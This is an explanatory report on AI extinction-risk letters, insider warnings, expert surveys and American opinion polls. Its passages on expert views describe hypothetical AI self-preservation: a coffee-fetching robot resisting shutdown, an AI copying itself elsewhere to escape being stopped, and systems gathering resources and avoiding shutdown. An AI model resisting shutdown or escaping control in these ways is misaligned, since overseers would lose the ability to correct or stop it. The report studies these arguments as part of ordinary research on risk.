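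In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence, 22-word statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and used an email system to check signatures. The center said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so researchers who feared that their concerns would sound like science fiction could now say they agreed with these signatories.

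The sentence contains no probability, no account of how extinction might happen, and no particular policy proposal, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it. Like the 2015 Puerto Rico letter, it attracted a wide range of people by leaving out what they disagreed about, but unlike that letter it named the worst outcome.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the three laboratories did not sign. A company can warn of extinction while continuing its work, but it can hardly ask the government to ban what it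 is trying to build. Its leaders may also sincerely oppose a ban, so a missing signature is not evidence that someone is hiding an opinion.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Company leaders could accept this demand. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed by the first evening. Fortune (2026) soon reported over 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

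Some signatories hoped mainly to show others that they were not alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list made on the first day, shows that 70 people had left comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the laboratories saw that the others wanted to slow down too.

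The comments also show how much people who signed the same letter can disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerously fast yet but wanted the option of slowing down. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the letter but did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced.

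Nearly a quarter of the signatories on that list, 267 of 1,134, were anonymous. Some probably disliked publicity, but others must have thought that signing by name was risky even though their bosses had signed. An anonymous signature adds to the total, but colleagues can't see whose it is, so it does less to encourage the people who are waiting.

Some people may also have felt pressure to sign the letter. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman says OpenAI helped shape the letter's language. The company also endorsed the effort, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its statement that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. When a company has helped write a letter and its chief scientist has signed, an employee risks little by adding her name and might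 even please her manager. The 330 signatures from OpenAI are therefore weaker evidence of private alarm than the same number would be on a letter the company opposed.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, a course project, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT, 143 people in total. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest through short online forms.

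Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. But they agreed that AI companies were moving too fast and thought it worth saying so in public.

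Perilli wanted to attract the attention of the press and regulators, and doubted that developers would let ethicists get in the way of building AGI. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, wanted to reach companies and hoped that the letter would give them "some cover" for being cautious. A manager who wanted to delay a product could point to the letter instead of admitting to private doubts. Reiner thought companies had slowed down as a result, but conceded that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

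The students called their sample exceptionally small and openly biased. Everyone in it had signed, so it cannot show why other researchers refused. The interviews also took place after the letter had become famous and companies had ignored its main request. Some signatories may have understated their original hopes, since few people like to admit that they expected something that did not happen. The paper is not peer-reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it represented them.

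Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to treat a list of signatures as a poll. Letters can correct the impression that nobody is worried, but the public could easily have wrongly assumed from this one that all the signatories expected a catastrophe and wanted exactly what the letter demanded.

### Leaving in order to speak

Hinton did not sign the pause letter, which came out while he was still at Google. When he left a few weeks later, he told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly. Nothing he said suggests that the company had threatened him, so loyalty seems to explain his silence better than fear. He signed the extinction statement before the end of May.

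Few researchers risk as little by speaking out as Hinton did. He had already won his field's highest prize and sold a company to Google, and he was past the usual retirement age. A researcher in her twenties who resigns in protest may need another job in the same industry.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

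Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it. Outsiders had seen people leave without complaint and, because the agreement was secret, could reasonably have concluded that they had no complaints.

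The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking to anyone except the companies. As The Hill reported, they asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to support a culture of open criticism. The letter begins by affirming AI's "unprecedented benefits", perhaps to keep critics from dismissing the signatories as opponents of AI. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, a much larger share than on "Pacing the Frontier", which employers had welcomed. California has since given legal protection to some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers.

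Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience, with more than 100 million people seeing his posts overnight. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence, and urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

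Jacob Coxon would have gained financially by staying silent. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees need to stay for six before any of their equity vests, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore gained nothing from making the company seem powerful, which weakens the charge of hype in his case.

He feared that a company under growing pressure to race would eventually cut corners. This was an informed person's forecast, and others with the same information could reasonably disagree. He was not exposing misconduct, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that he quit in alarm at what he had seen in three years "at the lab", but he spent most of those years at OpenAI.

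Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Both men had signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names six weeks earlier, so Hubinger's reply is better evidence that a senior researcher at Anthropic can say such things and keep his job than that Coxon prompted others to speak up.

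Employees elsewhere may be less free, as the disputed dismissals at OpenAI suggest.

### The case for blunt candour

Some people who fear extinction from AI think that too many experts have become used to softening their opinions. They argue that the field has plenty of explanations of the danger, but that researchers who find one convincing seldom tell their colleagues. They want these researchers to say what they believe as plainly as an engineer would report a crack in a bridge. If researchers seem embarrassed or apologise before mentioning extinction, their listeners learn that it is a strange thing to believe.

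They also object when people voice a more acceptable fear in place of their real one. A researcher who is mainly afraid of superintelligence might talk to a politician about terrorists using AI because that fear sounds more reasonable. The politician may then support counterterrorism measures that do nothing about superintelligence, or sense that the researcher is holding something back.

The advice is more demanding for employees of AI companies. Saying that AI carries serious risks is now routine, and executives in many industries say something similar about their products. An employee who says she wishes governments would stop every AI company, including her own, is saying something very different. If the employees who believe this never say it, lawmakers may conclude that nobody inside the companies believes it.

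Elon Musk's 2014 remark that AI was like "summoning the demon" is weak evidence that candour persuades researchers. Advocates of candour cite it because it drew wide attention, while Stephen Hawking's sober warnings that year seemed to change little. But AI was also improving quickly in 2014, and Bart Selman thought it was this progress that had changed researchers' minds.

One objection to candour is that it can reduce an employee's influence. Suppose she can persuade her company to test its models more carefully, but only while managers trust her. If she attacks the company on a podcast, she may lose that trust and gain very little, since Hinton and others have already said the same thing to a larger audience. She might do better to circulate a memo among her colleagues. This is sensible advice for one person, but if everybody follows it, the public and lawmakers won't learn how many insiders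 are worried.

Candour may also reveal less agreement than its advocates expect. Some safety researchers at AI companies do not want a ban. They may think that governments would never agree to one or would enforce it badly, or that the benefits of AI justify some risk. When these researchers decline to call for a halt, they are expressing their real views, and it would be wrong to accuse them of cowardice. The 2022 survey found a field that was openly divided about AGI. Where people privately disagree, speaking frankly makes the disagreement public, which is useful but will not produce a sudden consensus.

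Others worry that if experts warn loudly of extinction and the next ten years bring mainly useful products and ordinary harms, people may remember the warnings as a panic just when the danger becomes serious. Researchers can reduce this risk by admitting that nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. AI progress also seems unlikely to stall for so long that people forget why anyone was worried.

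### The proposal to stigmatise AGI developers

Some campaigners want to make building AGI shameful. They note that AI researchers are used to admiration and good salaries, have little experience of being disliked, and could easily find other work in computing. If the public came to see their work as immoral, many might leave. Investors, lawyers, landlords and chip suppliers might then avoid AI companies to protect their own reputations. The campaigners also expect a strong taboo to make regulation easier. They cite chemical weapons, which governments banned after the public had seen what gas did to soldiers in the First World War, and human cloning, which many countries outlawed after it became a scandal in the 1990s.

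Few people wanted chemical weapons or cloned children for themselves, but hundreds of millions use AI, and its developers promise cures for diseases. Gas had also already killed many people, whereas the extinction that campaigners fear from AGI has not happened and would leave nobody alive to object. A stigma might grow out of visible harms such as lost jobs, but the public might then demand protection for jobs rather than an end to the race to superintelligence.

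Stigma would also first drive out the researchers who care most about others' opinions or already have doubts about their work. Those who stayed would be the least troubled, and they would have fewer cautious colleagues to restrain them. Some of the work might move to military laboratories or to countries where it carried no stigma.

Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed blamed competition rather than individual developers, because any company that slows down alone is put at a disadvantage. A campaign to shun engineers and their families could also be unfair, since it would punish individuals for a problem that few of them could solve by resigning, and it could easily turn into harassment. Supporters of stigma can reply that competition depends on people agreeing to take part, and that those with well-paid alternatives have more choice than most.

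Stigma discourages candour, which depends on insiders who are willing to admit that their own work frightens them. They will admit it more readily if doing so does them little harm. Hubinger could agree with Coxon in public and go on with his research at Anthropic. If working there were considered a disgrace, agreeing would mean admitting to something shameful, and employees with the same fears would have another reason to keep quiet.

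## What AI researchers believe about the risk and whether argument changes it

Since 2016, thousands of researchers have answered anonymous surveys about AI's dangers, in which they can say what they think without a manager or reporter identifying them. Both sides of the public debate quote the results, often as a single number without the question researchers were asked.

### The chance of extinction

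The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In the autumn of 2023 it wrote to people who had published in the past year at any of six leading conferences and journals, and offered to pay them for taking part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analyses the answers of 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those the group could reach. Random subsets of respondents answered different questions, and 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent.

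The two averages differ because a minority gave very high answers. Individual estimates ran from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5. The mean is 16.2, and nearly half of it comes from the highest answer. Without that answer, the mean falls to 9.3 but the median is still 5. An answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5 per cent but up to 95 points above it, so the most worried respondents affect the mean far more than the least worried.

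Many respondents were much more worried than the median suggests. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median answer was 10 per cent, twice that of the general question, although a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But the result suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind, and that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

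Answers about timing have a similar problem. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. A researcher who distrusts speculation may put the risk of extinction at "5 per cent" because she was asked for a number, even if she would not bet on that estimate and it does not affect her work.

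AI Impacts conducted its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group invited 19,874 researchers and about 10 per cent responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers. The median on the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. People tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. If the two people in the imaginary group who said 5 say 10 instead, the median doubles while the mean rises by one percentage point. The lower response rate may also have changed who answered.

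Warnings from people inside AI companies can be much more alarming than the median researcher's estimate, even when the percentages are similar. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he meant within the next decade. The survey question that researchers answered had no deadline and also covered disasters that people would survive.

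Researchers' views on the danger changed little between 2016 and 2022. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction was already 5 per cent in 2016. In 2022, 54 per cent thought an argument for an intelligence explosion had at least about an even chance of being right, compared with 51 per cent in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

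Support for safety research grew much more, with the share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give it higher priority rising from 48 per cent in 2016 to 72 per cent in 2024. Researchers were already doing far more safety work by 2024, so wanting still more was a stronger demand. But they were divided on whether AI should slow down. In 2024, 34 per cent preferred faster global development over the next five years, 34 per cent slower development and 29 per cent the existing pace.

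All these answers came before the security incidents of summer 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly. That is a little above the 2024 result, but the sample is too small and the question too different to measure a change.

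### The 3 per cent figure

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which only 3 per cent of researchers prioritised existential risk. The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

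The 3 per cent figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 replies and sorted them into about fifty categories, giving some replies more than one label. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, and even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 per cent. Because the question asked for only the greatest worry, the low figure for existential risk does not show that the other respondents dismissed it.

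The team counted closely related fears separately. Replies about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control made up another 4 per cent, and replies about people losing power or purpose to machines made up 1 per cent. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 8.4 per cent, which would rank near the top of the list but is still a small minority. Karanam, who sorted most of the replies, has written that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control of future systems.

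In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of the respondents gave human extinction or disempowerment from AI at least a 10 per cent chance. Yet 83 per cent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity may still name fraud as her main worry, because she is certain that fraudsters are using AI today.

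O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues partly agree, warning that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. The open question avoids this problem but cannot measure how seriously people take their second or third worry.

The AAAI, whose 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public, set up another panel on the future of AI research, which surveyed 475 people and reported in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The second result is weak evidence of fear, because respondents had only two options and one sounded reckless. About 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until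 people could fully control such systems.

### How well experts know the argument

The usual argument that people could lose control of AI assumes that a capable system will try to keep running and gather resources, almost regardless of its final goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to resist shutdown even without a fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

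Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested whether experts know about instrumental convergence. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. While 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Field's summary describes this 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" the term, which understates respondents' familiarity with it. The detailed results show that another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. People can also accept the idea without knowing its name, and about half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

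People can also agree that researchers should be concerned without expecting a disaster. In the same survey, 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have held both opinions.

Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think the risks were overstated. But the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and their work requires them to know the vocabulary and have some concern about the risks.

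### Attempts to change experts' minds

Field's reading experiment found no significant difference in views between experts who read one of three warnings and those who read an ordinary magazine article. If skepticism came mainly from ignorance of the argument, the warnings should have reduced it. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a weak test of a long argument.

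In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 86 researchers who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already cared about them. The interviews mainly covered when AGI might arrive, whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether they would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down (Gates, 2022). Of the researchers interviewed, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

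Many researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions because they had seen similar failures in existing systems, but they were less willing to accept the argument about shutdown. Some said engineers would test systems first or could physically stop them. Gates replied that an AI as intelligent as a person might expect this and copy itself elsewhere. Others thought nobody could usefully predict the failures of machines so unlike present ones. Gates was sympathetic, and said that people who worried about AI in the 1950s could have done little without knowing about modern methods.

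Maheen Shermohammed and Gates later analysed 97 interviews, including some from outside the original group, and reported on a follow-up five to six months after the interviews. Fifty-one per cent of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the most encouraging evidence that argument can influence researchers. But the respondents were reporting to the person who had argued with them, and a lasting effect need not mean greater concern. Without a comparison group, the effect of the interviews also can't be separated from that of several impressive AI models released in the meantime.

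The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

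Months of discussion changed few minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as high. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's estimate as near 3 per cent, leaving out the superforecasters' figure. This estimate is unrelated to the 3 per cent in the London survey, which was a share of people rather than a probability.

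Participants' short-term forecasts have not shown which side to trust about extinction risk. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But when the institute compared individuals, those with more accurate short-term forecasts did not have systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

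In 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, with 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they read background material, questioned one another and looked for events that would change their minds. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions.

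By the end, the two groups could explain each other's positions, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. They also agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics' median chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Their dispute was largely about how soon such dangers would come. One of the most informative questions they identified was whether AI would be found by 2030 to be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

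A larger exchange of views also left experts divided over priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Anonymity limits the pressure to agree with prominent colleagues. In late 2025, 272 experts completed three rounds on 24 risks. They gave 18 of these more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as one. IDM reports that weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the experts' lists of their top three concerns.

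### Why the disagreement persists

Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the skepticism among ordinary AI researchers, most of whom had never heard of alignment when Gates spoke to them. It cannot explain the results of the tournament or the adversarial collaboration, whose participants spent weeks or months on the arguments. Explaining the case for AI risk may therefore influence people who have not yet formed an opinion but have little effect on those who have.

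Different background assumptions better explain the cases where argument doesn't change minds. Field found that experts' answers clustered around two views of AI. Some saw it as a tool without goals of its own, which people could always switch off, while others saw it as an agent that might resist. Someone who sees AI as a tool can understand instrumental convergence and still think it irrelevant to anything engineers will build. Londoners' assumptions about AGI were also linked to their concerns, with 5 per cent of respondents who thought it inevitable naming existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not.

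Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some see a chain of plausible steps towards disaster as a reason to act. Others give such reasoning little weight until they can observe the problem in a real system, because clever arguments about new technologies have often been wrong. Researchers in both groups may accept every step of the argument for AI risk and still estimate that risk very differently. Explaining the argument can help those who don't know it, but is unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

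The opinions in each group depend partly on who joins it. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, while those excited by it are more likely to build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many optimists about the field's potential. The forecasting tournament may have had the opposite problem, since about 42 per cent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of its superforecasters. Self-selection is even stronger among audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard, people gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent on a question similar to the AI Impacts one.

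Researchers' views also differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because company researchers know more about the newest systems, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join those companies.

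If worried people tend to go into AI safety, that still doesn't explain how they became worried. If an argument persuades some students and they go into AI safety, the researchers in other areas of AI will mostly be people it did not persuade. Experiments on those researchers would then underestimate how much argument had already changed beliefs.

Technical progress seems to have changed researchers' forecasts faster than argument has. The date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period with many public warnings, but thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, but so did the two most famous open letters on AI risk. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, so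 researchers could decide that powerful AI was much closer without deciding that it was more dangerous.

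## What the public believes about AI risk and how the question affects the answer

Three polls of Americans in autumn 2026 about whether AI might wipe out humanity produced headline figures of 73, 63 and 33 per cent. All three took place within about a month, so opinion is unlikely to have changed enough to explain the differences. AI researchers also gave different estimates of the danger when the wording changed, and most of the public has spent much less time thinking about it.

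### Three polls on human extinction

In the first poll, for Politico, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing AI. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

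When Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38 per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent not so concerned or not concerned at all (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

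A poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked about several risks from the growth of AI, and a third of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The Pulse of NH's reprint of the article reports that the poll surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, but asked only half of them some of the questions. The "high risk" group probably combines two answers, because UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese article on the same poll, describes about a third of Americans as rating the extinction risk high or very high.

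| Poll | Subject of the question | Strongest answers | Middle answer | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 35% somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico and Public First | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% significant risk or almost certain | 26% moderate risk | 63% |
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk | Not counted | 33% |

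The three polls' headline figures differ by 40 points, mostly because two of them include people who chose a middle answer and the third does not. The share of people who chose the strongest answer differs by only 5 points.

The close match between the strongest answers is partly luck, because concern and probability are different things. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. She could consistently tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, since she would never board a plane with those odds, and tell ABC that the risk is not high, since she expects humanity to survive. In Politico's poll, she would have had to decide for herself whether 2 per cent was a "moderate" risk or a "very small" one.

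Quinnipiac's question also made it easier to express concern, because someone could worry that a machine would threaten human survival and still expect people to defeat the threat. ABC's poll included extinction alongside more familiar dangers. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent of AI eliminating many jobs, and 54 per cent of growing economic inequality. Extinction may seem remote compared with hacking, which AI agents had already done that summer.

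Wording may not explain all of the differences between the polls. ABC's respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling, and they answered after the White House accord of 29 September, which may have reassured some of them. A pollster could measure the effect of wording alone by giving each question to a random third of one sample.

The answers also don't show how many people accept the argument that humans could lose control of AI, because someone who fears for human survival may be imagining a war between governments armed with AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

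### Slow down, pause or stop

Support for stopping AI depends on what other options a poll offers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov polled from 16 to 18 September wanted to stop AI completely, and that people preferred to slow it down. In Politico's poll a few days earlier, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Politico seems not to have offered slower development as an option, so people who wanted it had to choose a pause, continued development or "don't know".

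When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The word "until" makes stopping sound temporary, which may be why many more people supported stopping than in the CBS poll.

People also answer differently when they have to choose between safety and competition. CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23 per cent said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. Fox News found a similar split in late 2025, when eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead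 of countries like China. Many Americans apparently want both safety and a lead, but would choose safety if they couldn't have both.

Polls can make support for regulation look stronger by leaving out its drawbacks. When Quinnipiac asked about guardrails for AI without mentioning any drawbacks, 91 per cent of respondents thought it important to establish them. Support was nearly as high, at 86 per cent, for making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But many people already want slower development, so to them it is hardly a drawback. A harder test would be to ask whether people would still support regulation if it meant higher prices or later medical treatments.

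### A rise of three points

The same Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, this was the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. The rise came after a month of alarming news and may be a response to the warnings, but it may also be chance.

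Any random sample will contain somewhat more or fewer worried people than the country does. The standard error measures the typical size of this accident. For the difference between two polls, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving the answer and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had about as many, the standard error is

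√[(0.36 × 0.64)/1,277 + (0.39 × 0.61)/1,277] ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The rise of 3 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12 per cent of the time.

Statisticians usually rule out chance only when a difference is at least about two standard errors, which is 3.8 points here. If each poll had surveyed about 2,000 people, a rise of 3 points would just have passed this test.

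Actual polls are less precise than the formula implies. Some groups answer less often than others, so pollsters give their answers extra weight, which makes the result depend more on fewer people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports that such weighting multiplied the variance by 1.68 in its survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, which widened the margin of error from about 2.7 points to 3.5. If weighting had the same effect on the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more nearly a quarter of the time.

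The published percentages are also rounded, so the measured rise could have been anywhere from about 2 to 4 points. And when pollsters repeat a question several times, one result will be the highest even if opinion never changes.

Opinion may still have changed. By the simple formula, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Determining whether the September warnings frightened the public would require larger samples or several polls that moved in the same direction.

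The level of public pessimism is uncertain too. Only 11 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents thought AI was having a positive effect, and half were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll three weeks later, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, so almost everybody took a side. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than three to one in the first poll and by less than three to two in the second. People with mildly favourable opinions may have said they were unsure when the poll allowed it.

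### What has changed since 2023

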